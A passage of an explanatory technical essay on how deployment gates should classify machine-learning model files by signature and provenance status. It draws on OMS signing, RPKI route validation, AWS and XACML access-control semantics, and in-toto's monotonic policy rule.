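# How deployment gates should treat model files that carry no provenance attestation

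## What a deployment gate checks, and what an unattested model lacks

A deployment gate is a control that decides whether a machine-learning model may enter or run in an environment that an organisation governs, such as its customer-facing servers. Organisations need this control because the team that deploys a model is often not the team that trained it. The deploying team may download the model from a public hub such as Hugging Face or Kaggle. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) points out that nothing on those hubs indicates that an upload matches what the training team intended.

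A deployment gate can look for assurance about a model in an attestation, a signed statement that someone publishes alongside it. The attestation is evidence about the model, while the operator separately grants or withholds permission to deploy it (authorisation). Many models have no attestation, so the gate has to decide without one.

### The files that make up a model

A downloaded model is usually a directory of files. The sample output of *modelvet*, a small open-source tool for vetting Hugging Face downloads, lists ten files for tiny-random-gpt2, a tiny model with random weights that programmers use for testing. Three of the files hold weights, the numbers that training normally produces, each in a different format for a different software library. One, config.json, describes the shape of the network. Five belong to the tokenizer, which cuts text into the units that the network processes.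 The last is used by git, the version-control system that underlies the Hugging Face hub.

All of these except the housekeeping file can affect what the model does. The weights are useless without a configuration that describes how to arrange them, and the same weights give different answers with a different tokenizer. Some models also ship with adapters (small sets of extra weights that adjust the main ones) or with code that runs when the model loads. In large models, the weights themselves are split across several files. Hugging Face recommended pieces of about 20 gigabytes and capped a single file at 50, according to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025). The main exception to this multi-file layout is GGUF, a format popular for running models on personal computers, which packs weights, tokenizer and settings into one container. "Model artifact" here means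 the whole set, however many files it has.

### Digest, signature, attestation, provenance

A digest is a short string that a hash function such as SHA-256 computes from a file's bytes. Identical bytes always give the same digest, and changing one character of config.json gives a different one. Anyone who downloads the toy model can compute its ten digests in moments. Comparing digests shows whether two copies are the same, but not whether either is the right one. Publishing the digest next to the file adds little protection, since an intruder who can replace the file can often replace the digest too.

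A publisher signs a digest with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the private key's holder signed exactly that digest. If the toy model's publisher signed the digest of model.safetensors, one of the three weight files, a downloader could establish that this was the file the publisher signed, but what the publisher meant by signing it would be less clear. SLSA's *Software attestations*, part of a framework for securing software supply chains, describes such a raw signature as carrying a single bit of metadata, whose meaning the signer and verifier must settle between themselves. It might mean "we made this" or "this passed our tests".

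An attestation states explicitly what the signer is claiming. In SLSA's model, it has a subject, which identifies the artifact (usually by digest), and a predicate, which contains the signer's claims about it. An envelope around them carries the signature. For the toy model, the subject could be the digest of model.safetensors and the predicate "loads without error in our test suite". The signature then shows only who made the statement, which can be as long and specific as the signer likes.

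Provenance is the history of how an artifact was made, and it is one of the things a predicate can record. For the toy model, it would be the script that generated the random weights, the version of the library that ran it, and the seed. For a real language model, it would include the training data, the code, and any earlier model that training started from. Many publishers describe all this in an unsigned README, but anyone who can edit the repository can edit the README, so a gate gains little from reading it.

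### Signing and verifying under OMS

The common format for signing models is the OpenSSF Model Signing specification, or OMS. It comes from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, whose working group on machine learning released the signing software in April 2025. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, set out the format two months later. Signing takes the first four of these steps and verifying the last two:

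1. The publisher's tool goes through the directory and computes a digest for every file. It can hash very large files in portions, so that the work runs in parallel.
2. It writes a manifest, a list that pairs each file's path with its digest. The manifest takes the form of an in-toto statement, a standard layout for attestations, with the files as subjects.
3. It signs the manifest once. The publisher may use a bare key, a self-signed certificate, a certificate from a public or company authority, or the Sigstore service described below.
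4. It stores the manifest, the signature and whatever a verifier will need to check them in a "bundle". This is a separate file that sits beside the model, so the model's own files stay as they were.
5. The consumer's tool checks the signature on the manifest, computes the digests again from the files on its own disk, and compares each with the manifest. One mismatch is enough for failure.
6. It checks that the signer is the party from whom the consumer expected the model.

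In a demonstration, Red Hat signed the model directory for Granite 3.2 2B, a small language model from IBM, and verified it successfully. After Red Hat deleted config.json, verification failed with a signature mismatch, even though the weights had not changed.

If each file were signed separately, someone could combine the tokenizer from one release with the weights from another, by mistake or on purpose, and every signature would still be valid. Signing everything as one blob would prevent this, but the publisher would then have to process many gigabytes again after a small change to a configuration file. The manifest avoids both problems and also lets a consumer check only the files it will load, which for the toy model means one weight file out of three.

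The last step is easy to neglect, and the rest is worth little without it. Anyone can sign anything. An attacker who altered Granite could sign the altered files under his own name, and the digests would match the manifest perfectly. The verification command that IBM publishes for Granite therefore names both the address that must have signed, Granite.Preview@ibm.com, and the IBM login service that must have vouched for that address. (The command also tells the tool to skip git's housekeeping files, so "the whole directory" in practice means the files somebody decided to cover.)

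With Sigstore, the open-source signing service in step three, publishers don't have to guard a private key for years. The signer logs in with an identity provider, and Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, issues a certificate that ties a temporary key to that login. *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025) describes another component, Rekor, as an append-only ledger that records each signing event. The certificate lasts just long enough to sign one model, but verification still works afterwards because the publisher stores the certificate with proof that the event is in the log. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* adds that the log guards against a rogue insider who signs models in the company's name, though the log only makes the signature visible, so someone at the company has to monitor it.

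### Three claims that a gate might want to check

It is tempting to read "verification succeeded" as "this model is what it purports to be". That runs together three claims:

- these are the bytes that were signed;
- this party signed them;
- they were produced in this way.

A bare signature supports the first two. For the third, somebody has to write down how they produced the model and sign that account.

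The gap matters most where a model passes through several hands. Many people run quantized models, in which a third party has rounded the weights to fewer bits so that the model fits on smaller hardware. The third party can sign the rounded file, and a gate can verify that signature. But as Liu and Tsai (2026) observe in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, someone who inserts a backdoor during rounding can sign the result just as validly. The original developer's signature can't verify the rounded file, because it covers the original weights and rounding changes the bytes. To check that the file was made from the original weights by rounding alone, a verifier must repeat the rounding and compare digests.

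Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce eight quantized files, two from each of four repositories by one publisher. Using only what the model cards (the descriptions that accompany models) disclosed, they could reproduce one. They then supplied two details that the cards omit: a compiler setting that affects how floating-point sums round and, for some of the models, the exact format chosen for each block of weights. With these details, seven of the eight files matched bit for bit on an ordinary x86 processor. Those seven had been correctly quantized but incompletely documented, which is a reason not to treat missing provenance as a sign of tampering. The eighth file never matched. It was made with an older software release that adapts to the processor on which it is compiled. That may well fully explain the mismatch, but a verifier who sees only the mismatch cannot tell whether an unfamiliar compiler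 or an attack caused it.

A signed account of how a model was produced can still be false. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry project whose contributors include Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, builds its guidance around this possibility. In its *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a producer makes signed claims, and the consumer decides whether to trust that producer before checking the signature. If a claim is found to be false, everyone knows who made it and can trust that party less. CoSAI also allows signed claims about a model's properties, such as its benchmark score, but a signature alone does not guarantee performance, fairness or robustness.

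CoSAI arranges all this into three maturity levels, which correspond fairly well to the claims above.

| CoSAI level | What the publisher signs | What a gate can check |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic artifact integrity | The model's files, as one opaque object | The bytes and the signer |
| 2. Signature chaining and lineage | Links between a model and the models or other components it depends on | Also, which earlier artifacts it came from |
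| 3. Structured attestations, provenance and policy integration | Detailed statements about development, properties and compliance | Also, how it was produced, with automated rules applied to the answers |

Current practice, where it exists, is mostly at level one. CoSAI describes signed provenance as a goal for future releases of the OMS software. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025), a proposal for recording a model's whole life cycle, treats model signing as a building block that needs further mechanisms before anyone can trace full lineage. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) call it a core gap that publishers rarely bind claims about training data, code or security scans cryptographically to the artifacts those claims describe.

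An OMS signature is a minimal attestation, since it ties a named signer to a list of digests. Strictly, then, "unattested" means that the gate found no signed statement of any kind, which is one of several results a check can return. Many signed models will also fail a gate that requires provenance. The toy model has no signed statement, so *modelvet* reports "no_signature" for it. The gate can still compute the model's digests, but it has no publisher's statement to compare them with.

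### How many models are signed

A few large publishers sign their models. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, and calls NGC the first major hub to offer this. NVIDIA signs just before publication, which protects a model on its way to the customer. However, CoSAI notes that when models are signed at publication, an insider could have altered the files between training and signing. IBM also signs its Granite models, but labels the feature experimental and warns of breaking changes. Google and Kaggle have built a prototype that automatically signs each model at upload under the uploader's identity, which OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes as an experiment.

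As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a count of how many models across the public hubs carry an OMS signature. The closest thing to an estimate comes from *modelvet*'s developer, who wrote on a page from around July 2026 that such signatures are "essentially unadopted" on Hugging Face. The developer gives no numbers and has a tool to promote, but no available measurement contradicts the remark.

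The best-known study of the question, *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues, 2024), predates OMS. It compared Hugging Face with Maven and PyPI, which distribute Java and Python software, and with Docker Hub, which distributes container images. Signing on Hugging Face then meant signing git commits, the individual changes to a repository, and a repository could contain both signed and unsigned commits. The study found that 20.2% of the signatures on Hugging Face were sound, against 68.5% on Maven and 50.2% on PyPI. The 20.2% is a share of existing signatures, not the share of models that were signed, and it leaves out every model that had no signature.

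The study's explanation for signing rates has held up better than its figures. Signing was almost universal on Maven, which required it, and less common on PyPI, which had played it down. Well-publicised attacks and new security standards had no observable effect on signing. Hugging Face took no position on signing at the time. If publishers still respond mainly to registry rules, a scandal will not greatly reduce the supply of unsigned models, and operators can expect these models to keep arriving at their gates until the hubs require signatures or add them automatically, as in the Kaggle prototype.

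Better figures exist for missing provenance, although they count unsigned information. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that, of 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face, 29.6% named a base model in their metadata and 7.1% named any training dataset. Publishers who do not fill in a free-text tag seem unlikely to prepare signed attestations of the same facts. These figures may overstate how often the models that serious users download lack this information, since many models on the hub may be abandoned experiments (only 7.7% had received a single "like") and serious users may choose better-documented work.

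Liu and Tsai's census partly answers that objection because it samples by popularity. They took the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories in August 2026, of which 198 contained model weights. None recorded the full environment used to build the file, either in the file's metadata or on the model card, and only 19 cards named the release of the quantization software. One reason is that GGUF has no standard field for this information. For 148 of the 198, by the more generous of two counting rules, an outsider could still obtain the original weights and any calibration data. A determined operator can therefore often reconstruct some of a popular model's history, but the repositories do not supply a record that a gate could check automatically.

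Even when a model is signed, its signature may not be checked. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) finds that publishers are adopting signing, but that enforcement is still manual when servers download models, despite some tools that verify models inside Kubernetes, the software many companies use to run their services. An operator who accepted only signed models today could admit NVIDIA's catalogue and the signed Granite models, but would refuse nearly everything on Hugging Face if *modelvet*'s developer is even roughly right.

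## Five results of a check: valid, invalid, unattested, unregistered, undetermined

A gate that could only pass or fail models would return the same result for a Granite model with altered weights and for the toy model that nobody signed. The operator needs to tell these apart because somebody ought to find out who altered the Granite weights, while nothing suggests that anyone has altered the toy model. Five results are enough to separate the cases that call for different responses.

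### The check, step by step

Besides the model's files, the check needs the name under which somebody wants to deploy them, and the operator's policy. The policy is a list of entries, sometimes called a registry. An entry may approve particular digests, specify who must sign models of a given name, or record that the operator has withdrawn an earlier approval. The gate then works through these steps:

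1. It computes the digest of every file.
2. It looks for attestations, both in the bundle beside the model and in any other store that the operator has configured. If the search finishes and turns up nothing, the model is *unattested*, and the gate skips to step 4.
3. It verifies each attestation by checking the signature and comparing the signed digests with the ones it has just computed. If there are attestations but none of them passes, the model is *invalid*.
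4. It looks for a policy entry that covers the model by digest, name or signer. If there is none, the model is *unregistered*.
5. It compares the model and its attestations with the entry. If the operator has withdrawn approval of these digests, or the entry requires a different signer, the model is *invalid*. If a verified attestation satisfies the entry, the model is *valid*.

When a step cannot finish, for instance because a server does not respond, the result is *undetermined*. The one exception is when the gate has already found that the operator withdrew approval of these digests. The gate can then return *invalid* without waiting, because no response from another server could make the model valid.

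For example, a bank's policy might have two entries. One requires any model named Granite to carry a signature from Granite.Preview@ibm.com, an identity confirmed by IBM's login service. The other approves the digests of tiny-random-gpt2, which the bank's engineers use to test their servers.

| Result | Example at the bank's gate | Where the result arises |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | Granite 3.2 2B, complete, with IBM's signature | Step 5: the signature satisfies the entry |
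| Invalid | Granite with altered weights, which an attacker has signed under his own name | Step 5: the entry requires IBM's signature |
| Unattested | tiny-random-gpt2, which nobody has signed | Step 2: the search finds nothing |
| Unregistered | A model from NVIDIA's catalogue with a sound NVIDIA signature | Step 4: no entry covers it |
| Undetermined | Granite 3.2 2B, complete and signed, while the bank's policy server is down | Step 4: the lookup cannot finish |

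In the table's example, the signature is sound, and the model is invalid only because the bank's entry lists a different signer. The Granite directory from which Red Hat deleted config.json would also be invalid, but it would fail earlier, at step 3.

Existing guidance for ordinary software includes most of these steps but distinguishes fewer results. SLSA's *Build* recommends that a verifier check the signature on a provenance statement, confirm that the builder (the system that produced the software) is on a list of trusted builders, and compare the recorded build parameters with the expected ones. Under this scheme, an unknown builder and a forged signature both cause verification to fail. In-toto's *Validation model* comes closer to separating these cases. Its inputs include a list of recognised signers with their public keys, and its output is metadata that consumers should feed into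 a policy engine, which makes the decision.

The in-toto pseudocode handles a single attestation and has a to-do note for handling several. A gate must handle several, because anyone can write an attestation about anyone's model. If one bad attestation made a model invalid, an outsider who could add a file to a store that the gate searches could block any model. Step 3 therefore requires only one attestation to pass. The gate should still log the ones that fail.

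### Two kinds of absence

An unattested model lacks a statement from its publisher or anyone else, while an unregistered model lacks an entry from the operator. The bank can register NVIDIA's model right away by adding an entry, but adding one for the toy model would not supply its publisher's missing signature.

A model can be unattested, unregistered, or both. NVIDIA's model is attested but unregistered, while the toy model is registered, because the bank has listed its digests, but has no attestation. A quantized model an employee found on Hugging Face is probably both unattested and unregistered, and the gate should report both. If it reported only the missing attestation, the employee would look for a signature, and the gate would then refuse the model again because the bank had no entry for the signer.

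People can easily give too much credit to a model that is attested but unregistered. NVIDIA's signature is good evidence that the files came from NVIDIA, but a stranger who signed a backdoored model would get the same result, because in both cases the signature verifies and no entry covers the signer. Only the bank's knowledge of the signers distinguishes NVIDIA from the stranger, and the gate can't use that knowledge until someone at the bank records it as an entry.

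An entry may cover a model by name even though the attestation is missing. Suppose a copy of Granite reaches the bank without its signature file. Someone may have lost the file while copying the directory, or someone may have altered the weights and deleted the signature to hide the change. Strictly, the model is unattested, but the gate should return the matching entry along with the result, because the entry shows that Granite, unlike the toy model, is expected to have a signature.

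### Internet routing, the most developed precedent

Internet routers have sorted evidence in a similar way for over a decade. The internet consists of separately run networks, called autonomous systems, each with its own number. They use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to tell one another which blocks of addresses they can reach. BGP has no built-in check that the network at the start of a route, its origin, has any right to the addresses, so a network can attract traffic meant for another network, by mistake or on purpose.

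The Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI) adds the missing check. The holder of an address block signs a Route Origin Authorisation, which names the block, the network that may originate routes to it, and optionally a maximum prefix length. A prefix identifies a block by the leading bits its addresses share, so 10.20.0.0/16 covers every address with the same first 16 bits as 10.20.0.0. A higher number after the slash means a longer prefix and a smaller block. The maximum length sets the longest prefix, and so the smallest block, that the network may announce.

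Mohapatra, Scudder and colleagues (2013), in *BGP Prefix Origin Validation*, define two relations between an authorisation and a route. An authorisation covers a route if its block is the same as the route's block or contains it. It matches the route if it covers it, names the same origin network, and allows a prefix of that length. Every route then falls into one of three states:

- Valid: at least one authorisation matches the route.
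- Invalid: at least one authorisation covers the route, but none matches it.
- NotFound: no authorisation covers the route.

Suppose the only authorisation in existence lets network 64500 originate 10.20.0.0/16, with a maximum length of 18.

| Announced block | Origin | State | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.20.0.0/16 | 64500 | Valid | The authorised network announces the authorised block |
| 10.20.64.0/18 | 64500 | Valid | A part of the block, within the maximum length |
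| 10.20.0.0/16 | 64501 | Invalid | The authorisation covers the block but names another network |
| 10.20.7.0/24 | 64500 | Invalid | The right network, but 24 exceeds the maximum length |
| 10.21.0.0/16 | 64501 | NotFound | The authorisation concerns a different block |
| 10.0.0.0/8 | 64501 | NotFound | The announced block is larger than the authorised one |

The router marks the routes in the third and fourth rows Invalid. The third row is the routing equivalent of the attacker who signs an altered Granite under his own name. In both cases, a sound statement specifies who may use the name or the addresses, and somebody else is using them. The fourth row looks like a mistake by the rightful holder, who forgot to raise the maximum length before dividing the block.

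NotFound exists because many address holders have never published an authorisation. In *Validation of Route Origination Using the Resource Certificate Public Key Infrastructure (PKI)*, Huston and Michaelson (2012) observe that a system of positive statements would normally treat everything that fails to validate as invalid. That inference is unreliable while only some holders take part, so they add a third outcome, "unknown" (another name for NotFound), for routes that no published authorisation covers. They also advise networks not to reject a route merely because it is unknown, though that is a policy decision separate from the check. Model signing is also only partly adopted today, with even fewer participants.

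The analogy has limits. RPKI has one kind of absence where a model gate has two, because the address holders' signed statements serve as the registry. Router operators do not normally approve address blocks one by one, whereas a bank may well approve models individually. Routers also fetch authorisations from a separate repository, so a hijacker cannot hide the rightful holder's authorisation by leaving it out of his announcement. An OMS signature is usually distributed alongside the model, so whoever handles the directory can delete it.

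Routers are strict about their equivalent of a registered name without a signature. Some routes have a path recorded in a way that leaves the origin network uncertain. Mohapatra and colleagues assign these routes the origin "NONE", which no authorisation can match. Such a route is therefore Invalid if an authorisation covers the block, even though nothing in the route conflicts with the authorisation. The check reports the corresponding Granite copy as "unattested" but attaches the entry that covers it, so an operator can choose to be as strict as a router.

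### When the authorisation itself is broken

In RPKI, an "invalid" route is one that conflicts with a sound authorisation, although the word suggests a bad signature. This confusion came up in 2024 on a mailing list for network operators, after a presentation referred to "RPKI-invalid" routes where the implementation used a different test. Huston (2024) explained that "RPKI-invalid" describes an authorisation whose cryptography fails, for example because a certificate has expired or a signature does not match. Validation software discards such an authorisation because it can convey nothing useful. The term for a route that conflicts with the remaining, sound authorisations is "ROA-invalid".

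So a route becomes Invalid only when a sound authorisation covers it. If the certificate behind the authorisation in the example expired, the software would discard that authorisation and all six routes would become NotFound, including the suspicious one from network 64501. If a second, sound authorisation also gave 10.20.0.0/16 to network 64502, losing the first would change the announcement in the top row from Valid to Invalid, because the second would still cover the announcement but not match it.

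A model gate should not copy the rule of discarding broken evidence. An authorisation covers a block of addresses and exists independently of any particular route, so the expiry of its certificate doesn't suggest that anyone has interfered with a route. An OMS signature covers exact bytes, so if it fails to verify, either the files or the signature changed after signing, or the signature was never good. If the gate discarded the failed signature, it would treat the Granite directory with the missing config.json as an ordinary unattested model, and the operator would lose the only indication that something had happened to it.

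That reasoning applies only where the gate could carry out the verification. IBM may still change how it signs Granite, so an older tool may well be unable to parse a newer signature file. That failure doesn't show that anything is wrong with the model, so the result should be "undetermined", with a message that the tool needs an update.

RPKI also distinguishes withdrawing permission from prohibiting use. If an address holder revokes the certificate behind an authorisation, the affected routes become NotFound unless another authorisation covers them. To forbid the use of a block, the holder signs an authorisation for network number 0, which, as Huston and Michaelson explain, no real route may use. This authorisation covers all routes to the block but can't match any of them, so they become Invalid unless another authorisation matches.

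The same choice arises when a bank stops trusting a model. If an administrator deletes the entry that approved the model's digests, the gate will report "unregistered", as it would for a model the bank had never heard of. A colleague may then mistake the missing entry for a routine gap in the registry and add it back. For the gate to report "invalid", the administrator must record that the bank withdrew its approval. When an approval expires, the gate can reasonably report "unregistered", since nobody has found anything wrong with the model.

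### Explicit and implicit refusals

Access-control systems, which decide whether a user may read a file or change a setting, make the same distinction between a prohibition and the lack of a permission. In Amazon's cloud, users start with no permissions, and administrators write policies that allow or deny particular actions. AWS's *The difference between explicit and implicit denies* defines an explicit deny as one where an applicable policy contains a Deny statement, and an implicit deny as one where no statement allows or denies the action. The user can't perform the action in either case.

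The difference appears when somebody changes the policy. AWS gives the example of a policy that allows a user to view account settings and denies access to reports. The policy does not cover creating new policies, so the user cannot create them, but an administrator could permit it by adding an Allow statement. Adding an Allow statement for reports would have no effect, because a Deny statement overrides every Allow.

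For a model gate, "unregistered" is an implicit deny at most, and withdrawn approval should work like an explicit deny. In AWS, an explicit deny overrides any allow. In RPKI, by contrast, one matching authorisation makes a route Valid, even if another authorisation assigns the block to network 0. A gate should follow RPKI in not letting a stray failed attestation outweigh a sound one. It should follow AWS in letting the operator's own withdrawal outweigh any number of sound signatures. For example, a bank that finds a backdoor in a particular release of a model should be able to block that release even though the publisher's signature still verifies.

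AWS's distinction does not extend to checks that break down. XACML 3.0, an access-control language from the standards body OASIS, has a value for this. It splits the work between a decision point, which evaluates the policies, and an enforcement point, which grants or blocks access. The decision point returns one of four values:

- Permit and Deny, which have their ordinary meanings;
- NotApplicable, when the decision point has no policy that applies to the request;
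- Indeterminate, when it is unable to evaluate the request, for instance because of a network error or a mistake in the policy's syntax.

NotApplicable corresponds closely to "unregistered" and Indeterminate to "undetermined". OASIS's *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026), a draft that adapts XACML to formats other than XML, keeps the same four values. The enforcement point's response to NotApplicable and Indeterminate depends on whether its designer biased it towards denying or permitting access.

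XACML has no value for missing evidence, however. If a policy applies only to models signed by IBM and someone requests to deploy a model with no signer, the result depends on a setting called MustBePresent. When it is off, which is the default, the decision point treats the missing signer as an empty list. The list doesn't contain IBM, so the policy doesn't apply, and if there are no other policies the result is NotApplicable. When MustBePresent is on, the same request produces Indeterminate. The unattested model therefore looks like either one the operator has never considered or one the system failed to check, depending on a setting the policy's author may never have thought about. This is a good reason to give "unattested" its own result.

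A gate could borrow a refinement from XACML, where some procedures for combining policies label an Indeterminate result with the answers that were possible before the error. If the part that failed could only have produced Deny, the label records that. Similarly, a gate that has verified IBM's signature and found the matching entry, but cannot reach the list of withdrawn approvals, could report that the model is valid unless the bank has withdrawn its approval. This would be much more useful to the person on call than "undetermined" alone.

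### Keeping evidence and permission apart

A check could report evidence about a model and permission to run it as a pair, since each can be present, absent or contrary. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, proposes such a scheme for a related problem, reviewing what an AI agent did. Each action is classed as Authorised, Unauthorised or Indeterminate. Separately, the machine that ran the agent is classed as Attested if signed hardware measurements match what the operator claims was running, Contested if they conflict with that claim, and Expired if they are out of date.

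Sokolov is most interested in the combination of Authorised and Contested. Here the agent's log shows proper permission for the action, but the measurements indicate that a different model or a modified system produced it. A single pass-or-fail score would hide where the problem lay. Sokolov tested the scheme on an emulated security chip, using a digest in place of the model. Swapping the digest produced Contested, and replaying an old signed measurement produced Expired. The trial used an authorised action throughout, so it reached only three of the nine possible pairs, and an emulated chip gives no real hardware guarantee. The trial shows that software can compute the verdicts, and Sokolov claims little more for it.

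The vocabulary would need changes before a deployment gate could use it. "Unauthorised" covers both actions that nobody ever approved and actions whose approval was revoked, a distinction that AWS and RPKI preserve. On the machine axis, no term means that there was no evidence. Sokolov describes Contested as a discrepancy rather than an absence of evidence. This gap may matter little for a machine that its owner has set up to produce measurements, but models from public hubs usually lack evidence.

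*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes making permission itself a signed document. Under the proposed system, ADAS, an assessor would score a deployment from 0 to 100 on five dimensions: risk, alignment, externality (harm to third parties), control and auditability. If every score reaches the threshold for the jurisdiction and type of use, the assessor issues a certificate. The certificate states the permitted scope, the policy version, any conditions and an expiry date. It also contains a digest of the evidence file behind the decision, so that nobody can replace the evidence later without detection.

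Saparning's scoring rule needs work because it defines risk as the expected probability and severity of harm, yet requires the risk score to be at least as high as a threshold, which makes sense only if a high score means low risk. The certificate is more useful for a model gate, and it doesn't depend on the scores. It approves a deployment, which consists of a model together with its data, permitted actions, human oversight, shutdown controls and intended use. The same weights could be certified for sorting a hospital's post but not for advising its patients.

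Entries in an operator's policy should have a scope for the same reason. If the bank approved Granite for summarising internal documents and someone then tries to deploy it to the customer-facing servers, its signature still verifies. But no entry covers that use, so the gate should return "unregistered". An attestation from IBM could not supply the missing permission, because IBM does not decide which of the bank's servers may run the model.

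ADAS is less precise about missing evidence, which it handles the same way as invalid evidence. Before any scoring, the assessor checks that all the required evidence is present and intact. If any is missing or invalid, the policy either denies the deployment or sends it to a human reviewer, who would first have to work out whether the evidence was missing or invalid.

### What an operator should do with each result

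It helps to keep the software that produces results separate from the rules that act on them. Some manufacturers' routers applied policies that the operators had never configured. Bush (2018) responded in *Clarifications to BGP Origin Validation Based on Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI)* with a rule headed "Set State, Don't Act". Routers must evaluate every route unless the operator configures them otherwise, and they must not act on the result without the operator's instructions. The earlier standard initially labelled unchecked routes NotFound, the same label it gave to routes for which a search had found nothing. A model gate should mark unchecked models "undetermined", because "unattested" implies that someone looked for an attestation and found none.

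An invalid result calls for an investigation, but tampering is only one possible explanation, and in routing it may not be the usual one. *Beyond the Next Hop* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites recent studies which found that many Invalid routes come from faulty authorisations or legitimate practices rather than hijacks. The paper also reports 3,838 Invalid prefixes observed on 30 June 2026 in IPv6, the newer version of internet addressing. For 2,562 of these (66.8%), the same network was also announcing a larger block containing the prefix, and that announcement was not Invalid. This is roughly the pattern one would expect if networks were dividing their own addresses more finely than their authorisations allow, like network 64500 in the fourth row of the earlier table.

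The proportions may be different for models. A hijacker can forge the origin of a route by inserting the authorised network's number, and the route then comes out as Valid, so Mohapatra and colleagues describe their system as protection against misconfiguration more than security in the strong sense. But nobody can produce IBM's signature without access to IBM's credentials, so an attacker who alters Granite is more likely to cause an invalid result. The investigator can still rule out the ordinary explanations quickly. A fresh download shows whether the first copy was incomplete. If the fresh copy carries a sound signature from an unexpected address, the publisher can confirm through another channel whether it has changed its signing account. The investigator should also check the bank's own registry, since anyone who can edit the entries can make a good model come out as invalid.

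An unattested result calls for a search for the signature, which may exist in the publisher's original repository but be missing from the mirror that the bank used. Huston and Michaelson mention that routers sometimes receive a route before its authorisation because the two spread at different speeds, and a model's signature could similarly arrive after its weights. If the search finds nothing, the operator knows that the publisher probably never signed the model. For an unregistered model, the operator first checks whether another team in the organisation has already assessed the model or its signer. If no team has, somebody must do that assessment before an entry can be made.

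An undetermined result calls for another attempt, and XACML permits even an enforcement point that denies access unless the decision is Permit to resubmit a request. A retry helps only if the cause was temporary, such as a server restart. If the policy contains a syntax error, the gate will return the same result until somebody fixes the error. An XACML response can include a status code that distinguishes a missing attribute from a syntax error or an internal fault. If a gate reports the cause in the same way, its operator can tell whether to wait or make a repair.

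## Whether a missing attestation may be treated better than a failed one

If a bank refuses invalid models but admits unattested ones, perhaps with a warning, an attacker can easily get around the refusal by removing an invalid model's attestation. The policy seems natural because an invalid model comes with evidence that something is wrong, while an unattested model merely lacks evidence, as most models on public hubs probably do.

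### Removing the signature

Suppose the bank's gate follows this policy, and an attacker has gained write access to the storage from which the bank copies its models.

1. The attacker alters Granite's weights and leaves IBM's signature file in place. The digests no longer match the manifest, so the gate returns "invalid" and refuses the model.
2. He deletes the signature file, as anyone who can overwrite the weights beside it can normally do.
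3. The gate searches for an attestation, finds none, and returns "unattested".
4. The gate admits the altered model.

If a gate refuses models with failed attestations but accepts those with none, an attacker can alter a model file and delete its attestation without stealing a key or breaking any cryptography. The signature check still catches damaged downloads and attackers who forget to delete the attestation. The policy also discourages signing, because the gate refuses a model if its publisher makes a mistake while signing but accepts it if the publisher never signs.

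Keeping attestations in a separate store that the attacker can't reach gives only limited protection. If the gate looks up attestations by digest, it will find none for the altered Granite, because altering the weights changed the digest, so the attacker doesn't need to delete anything. To detect that a signature is missing, the gate also needs a record of what to expect for a model of that name. SLSA doesn't help here, because its attestation model lists the convention for finding an artifact's attestations as "TBD".

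### The monotonic principle

The in-toto Attestation Framework, which defines the kind of statement that OMS signs, has a rule that excludes the bank's policy. The rule is that policies should be monotonic, which means that ignoring an attestation can never turn a refusal into an admission. In the framework's example, a policy that refuses software when a "has vulnerabilities" attestation exists fails if somebody hides the attestation. It is better to refuse software unless a "no vulnerabilities" attestation exists, because hiding that one only leads to a refusal.

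To put this formally, fix the model's files, its name and the operator's policy. Let S and T be sets of attestations that the gate might find, including attestations that fail to verify. Let d(S) be the gate's decision when it finds S, and rank DENY below ALLOW. The policy is monotonic if, for every S and T,

S ⊆ T implies d(S) ≤ d(T).

Let f be a failed signature. The empty set is contained in {f}, so d(∅) ≤ d({f}). If the gate refuses the model because of f, then d({f}) is DENY, and since nothing ranks below DENY, d(∅) must also be DENY. A monotonic gate that refuses a model for a failed signature must therefore refuse the same model when the signature is missing. This restricts only the decision to admit, so the bank can still investigate a failed signature as possible tampering and handle a missing one with a routine search.

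GitHub, which hosts code and stores attestations for software built there, changed its verification to keep bad attestations from blocking legitimate builds. Its *Recent improvements to Artifact Attestations* (2025) announced that verification had become monotonic, meaning that once an artifact passes, adding another attestation cannot make it fail. In the notation above, if d(S) is ALLOW and T contains S, then d(T) is ALLOW, which is logically equivalent to the in-toto rule.

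The table applies the rule to five policies for a model named Granite. The scans come from the bank's own scanner, which signs its reports.

| Policy | Nothing found | Failed signature | IBM signature | IBM signature, scan finds backdoor | IBM signature, clean scan | Monotonic? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse if the only signature fails, otherwise admit | Admit | Refuse | Admit | Admit | Admit | No |
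| Admit everything | Admit | Admit | Admit | Admit | Admit | Yes |
| Require IBM's signature | Refuse | Refuse | Admit | Admit | Admit | Yes |
| Require IBM's signature, but refuse if a scan finds a backdoor | Refuse | Refuse | Admit | Refuse | Admit | No |
| Require IBM's signature and a clean scan | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Admit | Yes |

A gate that admits everything is monotonic, so the principle doesn't determine how strict an operator should be. It rules out rejecting files with failed signatures while admitting files with none. It also applies where the bank has approved a model without any signature, as with the digests of tiny-random-gpt2. If somebody places a junk signature beside those files, the check will return "invalid", but the bytes are still the ones the bank approved, so the gate should admit the files and log the junk signature.

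The principle applies to parts of an attestation as well as to the whole. SLSA requires software that reads its provenance format to ignore fields it doesn't recognise, and allows minor versions to add fields. If a new version added a field meaning "do not deploy", an older gate would ignore the field and admit the model. SLSA therefore requires minor version changes to be monotonic too.

### Hiding attributes in access control

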